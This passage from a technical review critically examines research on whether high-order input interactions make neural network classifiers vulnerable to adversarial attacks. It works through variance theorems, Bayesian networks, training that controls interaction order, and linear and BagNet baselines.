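They then expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the fully masked input. Each term is a coefficient times a product of powers of the units' distances from their baselines. Masking any unit in a term makes its distance zero, and the term vanishes. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S therefore collects the terms that involve every unit in S and no others. In the simplest of these terms, each unit appears once. If we keep only that term, the dividend under noise is

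w(S) = U · Π over i ∈ S of (1 ± ε_i/τ)

where U is the effect without noise and the signs do not matter because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Each factor has mean 1 and variance σ²/τ². Since the factors are independent, the mean of their product is 1 and its mean square is (1 + σ²/τ²)^|S|. The variance is then

Var[w(S)] = U² · [(1 + σ²/τ²)^|S| − 1]

A ten-unit pattern multiplies ten slightly wrong factors, and the errors compound.

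The variance grows exponentially in |S|, but for small noise this shows only in very large patterns. If σ is a tenth of τ, the bracket is 0.010 for one unit, 0.105 for ten and 1.70 for a hundred. Going from one unit to ten multiplies the variance by about 10.5, barely more than linear growth would. The proof assumes small noise, because it leaves out the chance that ε_i exceeds τ.

Both papers extend the result to terms with higher powers. Zhou and colleagues show that the mean square of such a term contains one factor greater than 1 for every unit in the pattern. A dividend is a weighted sum of many terms, so both papers argue only informally from single terms to a whole dividend. Ren and colleagues assume the weights have no particular structure, while Zhou and colleagues assume the terms are roughly positively correlated.

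A more basic problem is that the Taylor series has to reproduce the network's output. The Bayesian paper deals with networks of linear layers and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, and a series around the masked input describes only the piece that contains that input. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for these networks, although it is exact for a product of noisy factors.

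### Measured growth and the arithmetic of dividends

Ren and colleagues measured the variance directly, with σ = 0.05, on small networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and two tabular datasets. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test that included the larger image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Both teams averaged the variance over sets of the same size and found that it grew roughly exponentially with set size.

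This is faster than the theorem predicts for small noise. The group usually works with only ten to twelve units, because each additional unit doubles the number of dividends to compute. Over that range the formula is close to linear, so the measured growth probably has another cause.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on training, gives one possible explanation. The dividend of k units adds and subtracts 2^k network outputs, one for each way of masking the units. If every output has an independent error of variance s², the dividend has an error of variance 2^k · s², so going from one unit to ten multiplies the variance by 512. Errors on similar masked images are unlikely to be fully independent, so real growth should be slower, but the alternating sum still amplifies any unevenness in the outputs.

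This amplification occurs even if the network has no large patterns. The measured averages cover all sets of a given size, and the group reports that most of these sets have almost no effect on the output. U is close to zero for these sets, so according to the theorem their variance should be too. The curves may therefore mostly show amplified error in sets that the network does not use.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed a better measurement in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*. They kept only patterns whose effect exceeded 5% of the largest effect, and divided each pattern's mean effect by its standard deviation under noise. This ratio fell as patterns got larger, in both image classifiers and language models. They also found that small noise in the output can change the measured interactions considerably, and fitted a small correction to reduce this problem.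 Their result is the best evidence that the larger patterns networks actually use are less stable, although the alternating sum still amplifies any remaining error.

None of this applies to context order. The interaction Δv(i,j,S) always combines four outputs, however large the context S is, so independent output errors would give it a variance of 4s² at every context order. The Bayesian paper nevertheless reprints the attack results by context order as evidence that large patterns are vulnerable, on the grounds that dividends are the components of the context-order measure. That is true, but the measure mixes small patterns with large ones.

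### Flipping bits at random

A standard result on Boolean functions gives a cleaner version of the same idea, without a Taylor series. If each input is +1 or −1, any function of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. If each input x_i is flipped independently with probability p, its expected value becomes (1 − p)x_i − p·x_i = ρx_i, where ρ = 1 − 2p. Because the flips are independent, the expected value of a product of degree k is ρ^k times its original value.

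With p = 0.1, ρ is 0.8, so on average a degree-1 term keeps 0.8 of its value and a degree-10 term keeps about 0.11. The mean shrinks here because a product of +1s and −1s cannot grow, whereas in the Gaussian theorem the mean stays the same and the spread grows. In both cases, small independent errors compound across the units.

An AND pattern also becomes more fragile as it grows, but less steeply than a single product of the same size, because it includes products of lower degree. If an input of +1 means that a unit is present, a ten-unit AND pattern is the average of 1,024 products with degrees from zero to ten. When all ten units are present and each drops out independently with probability 0.1, the pattern remains complete with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

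These figures are averages over random flips. Someone who chooses which bit to flip can reverse a product by flipping any one of its inputs, whether the product has ten inputs or one.

### Why Bayesian networks might avoid large patterns

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, rather than the single number an ordinary network has. It predicts by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the resulting probabilities. Ren and colleagues study a common version in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian distribution. They argue that such networks are less likely to learn large patterns.

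The variance theorem covers noisy inputs, not noisy weights, so they first tested whether noise in the input and early layers could approximate noise in the weights. They took an ordinary network with the Bayesian network's average weights and added noise to its input and early layers, fitting the amount layer by layer. They then compared the two networks' final-layer features using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was between 0.06 and 0.16 for the four networks tested, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a crude alternative that gave every feature the same Gaussian distribution. The approximation seems to work well, at least in small networks.

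By the variance theorem, larger patterns respond more noisily in the substitute network. What remains is to show that training gives noisy patterns less weight. Ren and colleagues write the output on one input as a sum of U_S · C_S over patterns S. C_S is the pattern's activation, which fluctuates under noise with mean α_S and variance β_S². Minimising the expected squared distance from the correct output y gives

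U_S = y · (α_S/β_S²) / (1 + Σ over T of α_T²/β_T²)

The denominator is the same for every pattern. If two patterns have the same mean activation but one has twice the variance, that one gets half the weight.

This derivation assumes that the activations of different patterns are independent. Ren and colleagues justify this by saying that patterns usually overlap little. But with ten units, any two seven-unit patterns share at least four, so the assumption is weakest for the large patterns that the argument is about. The derivation also considers only a single input, where any mix of patterns with the right total does equally well, but a real task may require a particular large pattern. Ren and colleagues accept this, and say that the network would then have to reduce the uncertainty in its weights.

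Large patterns were weaker in Bayesian networks than in ordinary ones in three comparisons. In one, the ordinary network used the average weights of a trained Bayesian network. In another, the Bayesian network was made by adding uncertainty to the weights of a trained ordinary one. Neither comparison tests what the two kinds of network learn, because both networks in each pair have the same average weights. The difference must come from drawing ten sets of weights and averaging their predictions, which smooths out irregularities. The third comparison is more relevant because the two kinds of network were trained separately to the same training accuracy, but averaging still affects the measurement.

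Ren and colleagues also attacked two Bayesian networks and their ordinary counterparts with 20 steps of PGD. On census data, the Bayesian network classified 77.5% of the perturbed inputs correctly, and the ordinary one 75.2%. On television news data, the figures were 53.5% and 50.5%. These pairs also share their average weights, so the small advantage is not evidence that learning fewer large patterns makes a network robust. Random weights can also weaken an attack by making its gradients noisy, unless the attacker averages the gradients over many draws of the weights.

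### Training as a gradual loss of noise

The 2024 paper applies the same reasoning to the course of training. The group had observed that a newly initialised network has mostly medium-sized patterns. Early in training, small patterns replace these, and the network then gradually acquires larger ones. This later phase begins at about the time the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen, a usual sign of overfitting.

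Ren and colleagues explain this by assuming that training gradually removes noise from the weights. At each stage, they take the network's patterns to be the best fit to the outputs of the finished network, given the noise that remains. They assume that a pattern T has a noise variance of 2^|T| · σ², where σ² now stands for the noise level at that stage. The best fit is

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

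where w* lists the dividends of the finished network, J records which patterns are complete in which masked inputs, and c lists the noise variances. When σ² reaches zero, ŵ equals w*.

If we ignore overlaps with other patterns, a pattern of k units keeps a fraction 1/(1 + 4^k · σ²) of its final strength. The 4^k is the product of two factors of 2^k. One comes from the noise, and the other arises because a k-unit pattern is complete in only one of every 2^k masked inputs. With σ² = 0.001, a one-unit pattern keeps 99.6% of its strength, a five-unit pattern 49% and a ten-unit pattern 0.1%. Once σ² has fallen to one millionth, the five-unit pattern is almost at full strength and the ten-unit pattern is at 49%.

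Ren and colleagues found that this formula matched the distribution of pattern sizes during the later phase of training, in networks for images, text and 3D shapes. But they took w* from the finished network and chose σ² at each point in training to get the best match. They did not measure the noise independently, so the match shows that a single adjustable number can describe how the distribution shifts, but not that falling noise causes the shift.

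An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. They trained a small network to compute a single AND pattern over ten binary inputs. The network learned small patterns directly, but it first represented large ones as a mixture of smaller patterns, which it later removed. An AND of nine of the ten inputs is true for only 2 of the 1,024 possible input combinations, so networks might learn large patterns late simply because they are rarely complete.

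There is better evidence that large patterns generalise poorly. The Bayesian paper repeats a test by Zhou and colleagues that compares the average effects of patterns in training data with those in test data, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between one-unit and nine-unit patterns, the similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.38 for the census network and from 0.82 to 0.15 for the television network. Zhou and colleagues also found stronger large patterns in networks trained with more incorrect labels. These results are a good reason to distrust large patterns on new data, but a pattern that generalises poorly is not necessarily one that an attacker exploits.

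### Do larger patterns simply receive more noise?

One objection, for both meanings of order, is that higher orders include more of the perturbation. A ten-unit pattern has ten times as many perturbed units as a one-unit pattern, and a large context has more than a small one. High orders would then change more in almost any network, so the change would reveal little about how a particular network works.

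Cheng and colleagues reply to this in an appendix. They took patterns of different sizes in small photographs and, within each pattern, divided the length of the noise vector by the length of the clean pixel vector. The median ratio was about the same at every size, so the signal grows with pattern size roughly in proportion to the noise.

This result follows almost from arithmetic. When every pixel gets independent noise of the same strength, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of pixels, and so does the length of the image vector if brightness is similar throughout. Still, the reply answers the objection for Gaussian noise. If a network simply added up its units, a larger set would give a more stable result, because independent errors partly cancel while the signals accumulate. A fall in stability at a constant noise ratio therefore has to come from how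 the network combines the units or how the dividend is computed, rather than from the amount of noise alone.

The reply does not work for an adversarial perturbation, because the ratio compares only lengths and an attack optimises direction. An attack that changes every pixel by about the same amount could also have a nearly constant ratio at all sizes, but its changes are coordinated to work together on the complete image. If we mask 90% of that image, we are left with a fragment of a perturbation designed for a different input. With only 5% masked, the input is still close to the one the perturbation was designed for. The attack may therefore do more damage at high context orders because the attacker computed it on the complete image, even if the network's low-order interactions are just as fragile. This problem does not arise with Gaussian noise, because its value at each pixel does not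 depend on the other pixels or on the image.

A fair test would compute a new attack for each context. It would mask everything in the image except a context S and a pair i and j, run PGD on that masked image with the usual limit per pixel, and measure how much Δv(i,j,S) changes. The control would be perturbations with the same size at each pixel but random signs. If high-order interactions still changed most, the claim that they are the most sensitive to attacks would be much stronger. If low-order interactions changed as much when attacked directly, the original result would largely be due to optimising the attack on the whole image.

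Such a test would take a lot of computation if it used thousands of contexts for each image, as the original study did, but a smaller sample would be enough. It would also need a network that can recognise heavily masked images.

### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Zhou and colleagues made one measurement with real attacks. They took the patterns with substantial effects on a clean input, perturbed the input with PGD, and measured what share of these effects changed sign. The share rose with pattern size in two image classifiers and two networks for tabular data. This tests robustness more directly than any variance measurement. But it counts a weak pattern that barely changes sign the same as a strong one that reverses completely, and weak patterns flip more easily. The attack was also computed on the whole input, so the problem of the previous test remains.

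Even when random noise and attacks both do more damage to large patterns, how much more can differ greatly between the two. Suppose a hundred units contribute a total of 1 to the output, and each pattern follows the product formula from the variance theorem. Random noise has a standard deviation of τ/10 per unit, and an attacker may shift each unit by at most τ/10.

| How the 100 units form patterns | Typical change under random noise | Loss under the worst perturbation |
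|---|---|---|
| 100 patterns of one unit | 1% | 10% |
| 10 patterns of ten units | 10% | 65% |
| One pattern of 100 units | 131% | almost 100% |

Small patterns are safer in both columns, which gives some support to the group's view. But testing with random noise greatly overstates their advantage. From the top row to the bottom, the change under noise grows about 130-fold, while the loss caused by the attacker grows only tenfold. With a hundred separate patterns, random errors mostly cancel, but the attacker's changes don't because they push every unit in the harmful direction.

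In a score that adds up n equally weighted units, the worst perturbation changes the score about √n times as much as typical random noise of the same size per unit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Such a score can be almost unaffected by random noise and still be easy to attack, even though it contains no interactions between units.

The table also assumes that every unit has the same τ, the shift that removes its effect completely. If the one-unit patterns responded ten times as steeply, a shift of τ/10 would eliminate them all. Robustness to a chosen perturbation therefore depends on both how steeply the output responds to each unit and how many units must act together, and attackers can fool even purely additive models.

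## Networks trained to rely on chosen interaction orders

Experiments on attacked images don't change which orders a network uses, so they cannot show whether high-order interactions make a network vulnerable or merely occur in vulnerable networks. Testing this requires changing the orders a network uses and then attacking it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, presented at ICLR 2022, by adding two new losses to training. Deng and colleagues expanded the work in their 2025 paper on the interaction bottleneck. Both versions report that networks trained to use low orders resist attacks best and those trained to use high orders resist them worst.

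### Strong ends and a weak middle

"Order" in both papers means context order. For each order m, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over pairs and inputs, then divide by the average over all orders to get the relative strength J⁽ᵐ⁾. In ordinary networks, J is high when m is below about 0.1n or above about 0.9n, and lower in between. This pattern is the "interaction bottleneck" of the title. The conference version found it in convolutional networks and in small networks for tabular data. The 2025 version adds vision transformers, language models and classifiers of 3D shapes. The pattern appears by the tenth pass through the training data.

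J can be low at middle orders even when pairs of units interact there, because the measure averages over contexts before it drops the sign. A pair that reinforces in half of its contexts and interferes in the other half counts as having no interaction. The contexts also vary most at middle orders, where a pair has about 10⁷⁵ of them in an image with 256 units, compared with one at m = 0 and one at m = n − 2.

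The team's own explanation relies on the same cancellation, applied to training. Each context pulls the network's weights in some direction. If these pulls are independent and average to zero, they cancel most at the orders with the most contexts, and the strength of learning is proportional to

F⁽ᵐ⁾ = (n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1) · √C(n − 2, m)]

With n = 256, this formula makes the middle order about 10⁻³⁸ times as strong as order 0, a far deeper dip than any measured. Deng and colleagues match the measured curves by replacing n with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. But contexts that share half their patches are unlikely to contribute independently, and the need for a smaller n suggests the same.

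### What "low-order" means for a network

Ordinary networks have strong interactions at both low and high orders, so neither "low-order" nor "high-order" describes them. Low orders have larger weights in the output, so equal strength at low and high orders does not mean equal influence. Because J always averages to 1 over the orders, suppressing high orders raises J at low orders even if the low-order interactions themselves stay the same.

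Deng and colleagues' measure does not support their description of low-order networks as relying on "simple, localized interactions". A two-unit pattern contributes equally at every context order, so a network with only such patterns would have a flat curve. A pair's interaction can fade as the context grows only if larger patterns cancel the smaller ones.

A function of three units that outputs 1 whenever at least one of them is present is purely low-order by context order, because every pair has an interaction of −1 at m = 0 and 0 at m = 1. Yet its Harsanyi dividends are 1 for each single unit, −1 for each pair and 1 for all three, so it contains the largest pattern possible. The function is low-order because its units are redundant, meaning that once one is present, the others add nothing.

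### The output difference and the two losses

The two losses never compute an interaction directly. They work with the network's average output on masked inputs. Draw a random set S₂ that contains a share r₂ of the units, and inside it a smaller random set S₁ that contains a share r₁. The output difference is

Δu(r₁, r₂) = mean of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)]

The reason for the factor r₂/r₁ becomes clear if we apply the decomposition of the output to a random set of k units. Let μ̄ be the average effect of a single unit and Ī⁽ᵐ⁾ the average interaction over all pairs. The average output on k units is then

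V(k) = v(∅) + k · μ̄ + Σ from m = 0 to k − 2 of (k − 1 − m) · Ī⁽ᵐ⁾

The single-unit part grows in proportion to k, so subtracting a scaled-up output of the smaller set removes that part and leaves only interactions and a multiple of v(∅). The weight of Ī⁽ᵐ⁾ in Δu is (r₂/r₁ − 1)(m + 1) up to m = r₁n − 2, then r₂n − m − 1 up to m = r₂n − 2, and zero above that.

In the four-unit image from the worked example, V(2) is 1/6 and V(4) is 3, so Δu(0.5, 1) = 3 − 2/6 = 8/3. The average interactions at m = 0, 1 and 2 are 1/6, 1/6 and 13/6, and their sum with weights 1, 2 and 1 is also 8/3.

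The weights rise in a straight line to a peak near r₁n and fall to zero near r₂n, so Δu also includes orders below the intended range. With many units, the share of the weight inside the range is (r₂ − r₁)/r₂, which is 57% for 0.3 to 0.7 but only 30% for 0.7 to 1, the range Deng and colleagues use to suppress high orders.

To turn Δu into a loss, they compute it separately for each category from that category's raw score, then convert the results into probabilities as if they were ordinary scores. The encouraging loss L⁺ is the usual classification loss on these probabilities. It is small when Δu alone points to the correct category. The suppressing loss L⁻ is the negative entropy of the same probabilities, and it is smallest when Δu is equal for all categories and so reveals nothing about the answer. The full training loss is

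L = L_cls + λ₁ · L⁺(r₁, r₂) + λ₂ · L⁻(r₁′, r₂′)

where L_cls is the ordinary loss on complete inputs and the two λ values set the strength of control. The extra computation on masked inputs roughly triples training time. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it rose from about 9 hours to 27.

The losses shifted J mostly where the team intended, even though the weights were spread out. Larger λ values shifted J more, and combining two encouraging losses could produce a curve with two peaks.

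The case r₁ = 0 matters for the robustness results. The ratio r₂/r₁ is then undefined, so Deng and colleagues use the average of v(S₂) − v(∅) instead, and the single-unit effects no longer cancel. Apart from the correction for the blank input, L⁺(0, 0.5) trains the network to classify inputs with half their units masked, while L⁻(0, 0.5) trains it to be undecided on them.

### Accuracy under attack

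The team trained order-controlled versions of several image classifiers but reports accuracy under attack only for small networks on two tabular datasets. On the census data, the network uses 12 features to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. On the television data, it uses 10 features to predict whether a clip is a commercial. The networks have five or eight fully connected layers, with 100 neurons in each layer except the last.

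The attack was untargeted PGD with a step size of 0.01. It ran for 100 steps with an L∞ limit of 0.6 on the census data, and for 50 steps with an L∞ limit of 0.2 on the television data.

| Accuracy under attack | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Television, 5 layers | Television, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Ordinary | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
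| Middle-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The ranking is the same in all four columns. Low-order networks scored 2.8 to 5.3 percentage points higher than ordinary ones. High-order networks scored about 5 points lower than ordinary ones on the television data, but the loss was much larger on the census data, at 31 and 37 points.

None of these networks is robust in a practical sense. Both tasks have only two categories, so a classifier that always gave the more common category would score at least 50% under any attack.

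The middle-order networks are a problem for the claim that high-order interactions are the main source of vulnerability. Ordinary networks have strong high-order interactions, which Deng and colleagues found to be stronger in tabular networks than in image classifiers. If the claim were right, shifting strength from the low and high orders to the middle should have made the networks less vulnerable, but on the census data they scored more than 21 points below ordinary ones. They may have done worse because they also lost their low-order interactions, which might be protective. Or the encouraging loss may have made the interactions larger overall, which a relative measure such as J cannot show.

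### How the two versions differ

All sixteen figures in the 2025 paper's table match those in the conference appendix to two decimal places, so the later paper seems to reprint the earlier experiment's results. But the two versions describe the training differently.

| | Conference appendix | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order | L⁺(0, 0.5) and L⁻(0.6, 1), both with λ = 10 | L⁻(0.7, 1), λ = 1 |
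| Middle-order | L⁺(0.3, 0.7), λ = 10 | L⁺(0.3, 0.7), λ = 1 |
| High-order | L⁺(0.6, 1) and L⁻(0, 0.5), both with λ = 1 | L⁻(0, 0.5), λ = 1 |

The 2025 settings are the same as those the conference version used for its image classifiers. The conference appendix gives settings specifically for the robustness experiment, so the attacked networks were probably trained with those. If so, the extra losses had ten times as much weight in the low-order networks as in the high-order ones.

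The conclusions have also become stronger. In the conference appendix, Deng and colleagues write that order "does not fully determine" robustness, because the interactions of adversarially trained networks also resist attacks better. In 2025, they conclude from the same figures that low-order interactions largely support robustness and that vulnerability stems primarily from high-order ones. The earlier wording fits better with the 2021 finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks work more through low- and middle-order interactions.

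### Costs in fitting and global structure

The 2025 paper adds an experiment on how well order-controlled networks fit their training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the low-order AlexNet had a training loss of 0.093, against 0.004 for both the ordinary and high-order versions. The gap between training and test loss was 0.384 for the low-order network, 0.580 for the ordinary one and 0.761 for the high-order one. The gaps had the same ranking for VGG-16 and for both networks on Tiny-ImageNet.

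Deng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which high orders improve fitting and low orders improve generalisation. The data support only the claim about low orders. High-order image classifiers fitted no better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Low-order networks fitted worse too, but they had the lowest test loss in all four comparisons, calculated by adding the gap between training and test loss to the training loss. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the test loss was 0.477 for the low-order network, 0.584 for the ordinary one and 0.765 for the high-order one.

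The networks nevertheless had similar test accuracy, so much of the difference in loss probably comes from confidence. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence adds far more to the loss than one at 60%. Many regularisers (training methods that discourage overfitting) also raise training loss and reduce overconfidence. A network trained with strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, might therefore have the same drawbacks and benefits without any deliberate control of interaction order.

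The other stated drawback of low-order networks is that they represent global structure less well. The team masked patches of test images either at random positions or only around the edges, leaving the centre intact. They reasoned that a network that relies on an object's overall shape should do much better when the centre is intact. High-order networks benefited most from an intact centre, while low-order networks benefited little and sometimes did better with random masking.

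But the training losses also mask patches at random positions. L⁻(0, 0.5) trains the high-order networks to give no clear prediction when a random half of the image is hidden, so it is designed to produce poor accuracy under random masking. Low-order training has the opposite effect, since L⁻(0.7, 1) keeps scores on randomly masked images roughly proportional to scores on complete ones. The test may therefore show only which kind of masking each network was trained on. Shuffling the patches of complete images would be a fairer test of whether the networks use global structure, because it destroys the layout without hiding anything.

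### Is order the cause?

Setting the interaction order during training improves on comparing existing networks, but it supports a causal conclusion only if the losses change nothing else that affects robustness.

Clean accuracy probably does not explain the large differences in the attack results. Deng and colleagues report that networks trained with several combinations of the losses, including the two used for the attacked low-order and high-order networks, differed in accuracy by no more than about one percentage point on complete inputs. But the table of attack results does not list clean accuracy for each network, and a one-point difference matters when the gain is only three points. Clean accuracy also varied more among image classifiers. On 50 categories of Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet's clean accuracy ranged from 53.88% for the middle-order version to 58.68% for the low-order one, with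 56.00% for ordinary training.

The use of only one attack, at one strength per dataset, is a more serious concern for the low-order gain. A stronger attack might remove this gain of three to five points, while it could only lower the high-order results further. The proper test would be an adaptive attack, designed around the particular defense. The table also gives a single figure per network, with no range over repeated training runs, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

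Masked training is the most plausible rival explanation. According to the conference appendix, training for the low-order networks gave the loss on half-masked inputs ten times the weight of the ordinary loss. An attacker can move features towards their average values, as masking does, and if the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 0.6 allows a large change. The low-order networks were therefore trained on correctly labelled inputs with distortions related to the attack.

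The high-order networks, by contrast, had to produce uncertain outputs with half the features masked and confident outputs with all of them present, so their output had to change steeply between the two. PGD exploits steep changes, so this steepness could explain the drop in robustness even if interaction order had no effect of its own.

Training also exposed the middle-order networks to masked inputs, yet they became less robust, so such exposure is not enough to make a network robust. But L⁺(0.3, 0.7) rewards correct answers from the difference between two masked outputs. A network can achieve this by making its output on the smaller set worse, so L⁺(0.3, 0.7) does not train it to classify masked inputs correctly.

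Order cannot be completely separated from masking, because masking is part of its definition, but some controls would help. One could train networks on half-masked copies with the same weight of ten but without L⁻. If they matched the low-order networks under attack, suppressing high orders would have added no robustness. One could also compare networks whose outputs are equally steep but whose J curves differ. The team already trained networks with λ values from 0.01 to 10 and measured how J changed. Attacking those networks as well would show whether robustness rises steadily as the high orders weaken.

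No other group appears to have set interaction order during training and then measured robustness. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 concern superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that, in toy models, vulnerability rose with superposition and adversarial training reduced superposition. But the robust models were often more robust than their superposition would predict, so superposition cannot be the whole explanation.

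*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a toy experiment with 70 features built to be non-robust. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70, even when standard training kept every feature. This suggests that adversarial training specifically removes vulnerable features rather than reducing overlap in general.

These studies also have difficulty changing one property at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the strongest control so far widens the network, which increases its capacity as well as reducing overlap. Whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity would improve robustness without harming accuracy is still unknown.

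## Attacks on classifiers that have few or no interactions

Networks trained to suppress high-order interactions still have many low-order ones, so measuring how vulnerable a classifier is when its inputs do not interact at all requires a different model, such as a linear classifier. A linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it has no interactions at any context order and no pattern larger than one unit. If relying on low orders were enough to make a model robust, linear classifiers should be very hard to fool.

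They are in fact easy to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why, and argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Let w be the weights, x the input and η a perturbation in which no element exceeds ε. The output on the perturbed input is

wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

The attacker gets the largest shift by changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is a, the shift is

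wᵀη = ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε · a · n

The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit ε stays the same. If a colour image has 150,528 values and the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing each value by one brightness level, or 1/255 of the range, shifts the output by about 5.9.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument with logistic regression, which puts one weighted sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability. Their model had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% under attack with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That limit is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Under the same attack, a linear classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9%. A nonlinear maxout network had an error rate of 89.4%, although a single-step attack suits a linear model better than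 a nonlinear one.

They also trained maxout networks on digits with random noise. These networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarially perturbed digits, depending on the type of noise, whereas adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This is another reason not to infer robustness to attacks from arguments about random noise.

### Ten units that do not interact

A made-up classifier with two categories and ten units shows what such an attack looks like in the input game. Its logit, the log-odds of the correct category, is −5 plus 1 for each visible unit, so the whole image has a logit of 5 and the correct category has a probability of 99.3%. If a perturbation cuts each unit's contribution from 1 to 0.2, the logit falls to −3, the probability falls to 4.7%, and the decision flips. Each unit adds the same amount whatever else is visible, so every interaction in the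 logit is zero before and after the attack.

In the decomposition of the output, the whole effect is in the single-unit terms v({i}) − v(∅). Each of the ten terms falls by 0.8, which gives the full drop of 8. Ren and colleagues left these terms out of their 2021 study as too small to matter. But the linear argument is based on the fact that many small terms can have a large sum. With 256 grid cells, a fall of about 0.03 per cell would account for the attacking utility of 8 in their experiments.

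Checking this would have taken little compute. The single-unit terms require 257 network outputs per image, one for each cell and one for the blank image, whereas sampling 200 pairs and 100 contexts requires 80,000 outputs for just one context order. The terms may well be small in a deep network, which can extract little information from one cell in an otherwise blank image, but the study should have reported them.

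### Interactions created by the choice of output

Ren and colleagues did not use the logit as v. They used the log-probability of the correct category, which levels off as that category becomes almost certain. In the ten-unit classifier, this alone creates interactions. At m = 4, the interaction of any pair on the clean image is

log σ(1) − 2 log σ(0) + log σ(−1) ≈ −0.240

where σ is the logistic function. After the attack, it is about −0.001. The units seem to interfere with each other on the clean image only because further evidence adds less once the category is already likely.

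The log-probability of the correct category falls by 3.04 in total. The single-unit terms fall by 7.90, and the interaction terms rise by 4.86. Someone who looked only at the interaction terms could therefore conclude that the attack had made the correct category more likely.

In this classifier, the change is largest at the middle order, but with more categories it can be largest at high orders. Suppose there are 1,000 categories and each score is a plain sum of contributions from ten units, both before and after the attack. All the scores are 0 on the blank image. On the clean image, each unit adds 1.5 to the correct category's score, for a total of 15. The attack reduces that contribution to 0.7 and makes each unit add 0.8 to the score of one wrong category, which then wins by 8 to 7.

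| Interaction of any pair | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, clean | −0.012 | −0.482 | −0.004 |
| Log-probability, attacked | −0.003 | −0.045 | −0.134 |
| Log-odds, clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds, attacked | −0.001 | −0.033 | −0.153 |

When few units are visible, nearly all the probability outside the correct category goes to the 998 categories other than the correct and wrong ones. The wrong category gets a large share only when most units are visible, and the curve bends there.

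With log-probability, the attack lowers the highest-order interaction, as in the 2021 study, but raises the middle-order one by more, unlike in that study. The results with log-odds, which Sumiyasu and colleagues used in their independent test, match their findings much better. The attack creates negative interactions that grow stronger with order, and their test also found stronger high-order interactions and a shift towards negative values. So a classifier with no interactions in any of its scores can produce the main observation behind the order claim.

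Some of the high-order change may therefore come from the choice of v, although the real networks were not necessarily additive, and Sumiyasu and colleagues found interactions on clean images. Repeating the experiments with v as the correct category's raw score minus the wrong category's would remove the effect of the original choice, since the difference between two sums is also a sum.

### Near-linear attacks on networks with large patterns

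One objection to the linear explanation is that deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this for piecewise linear networks by examining the linear pieces between a clean image and a perturbed one. It reports that many pieces separate the two images, and that the direction of a single-step attack crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. That conclusion goes too far, because the number of pieces does not show how much the slope changes between them, and a function with many pieces can still be almost linear.

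The two accounts also apply to changes of different sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues consider small changes to a complete image, whereas interactions in the input game come from masking whole units. For example, an output might be the product of ten units, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked, so that its only pattern contains all ten. If an attack lowers each unit to 0.99, the product falls by 9.6%, compared with 10% if the ten changes added up. The attack's effect is almost linear, even though in the input game all the damage is to the largest possible pattern.

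Both accounts can therefore be true of the same attack on a deep network. The linear argument shows that attacks don't always need interactions, which is consistent with the finding that attacks on ImageNet networks do more damage when most of the image is visible.

They conflict more directly over remedies. Goodfellow and colleagues report that nonlinear models such as RBF networks are less vulnerable. An RBF unit responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored example. In its simplest form, its output is a product with one factor per pixel, so its pixels interact in patterns of every size, which the order account would count as a weakness. (The logarithm of that product is a sum, with no interactions, so here too the answer depends on the choice of v.)

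### BagNet

Linear classifiers on raw pixels are far too weak to recognise photographs, so BagNet is a more realistic test case. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so that each final feature depends only on a small square patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes evidence for every category from each patch and averages it over the image, ignoring where the patches are. With 33-pixel patches, the correct category was among the network's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet.

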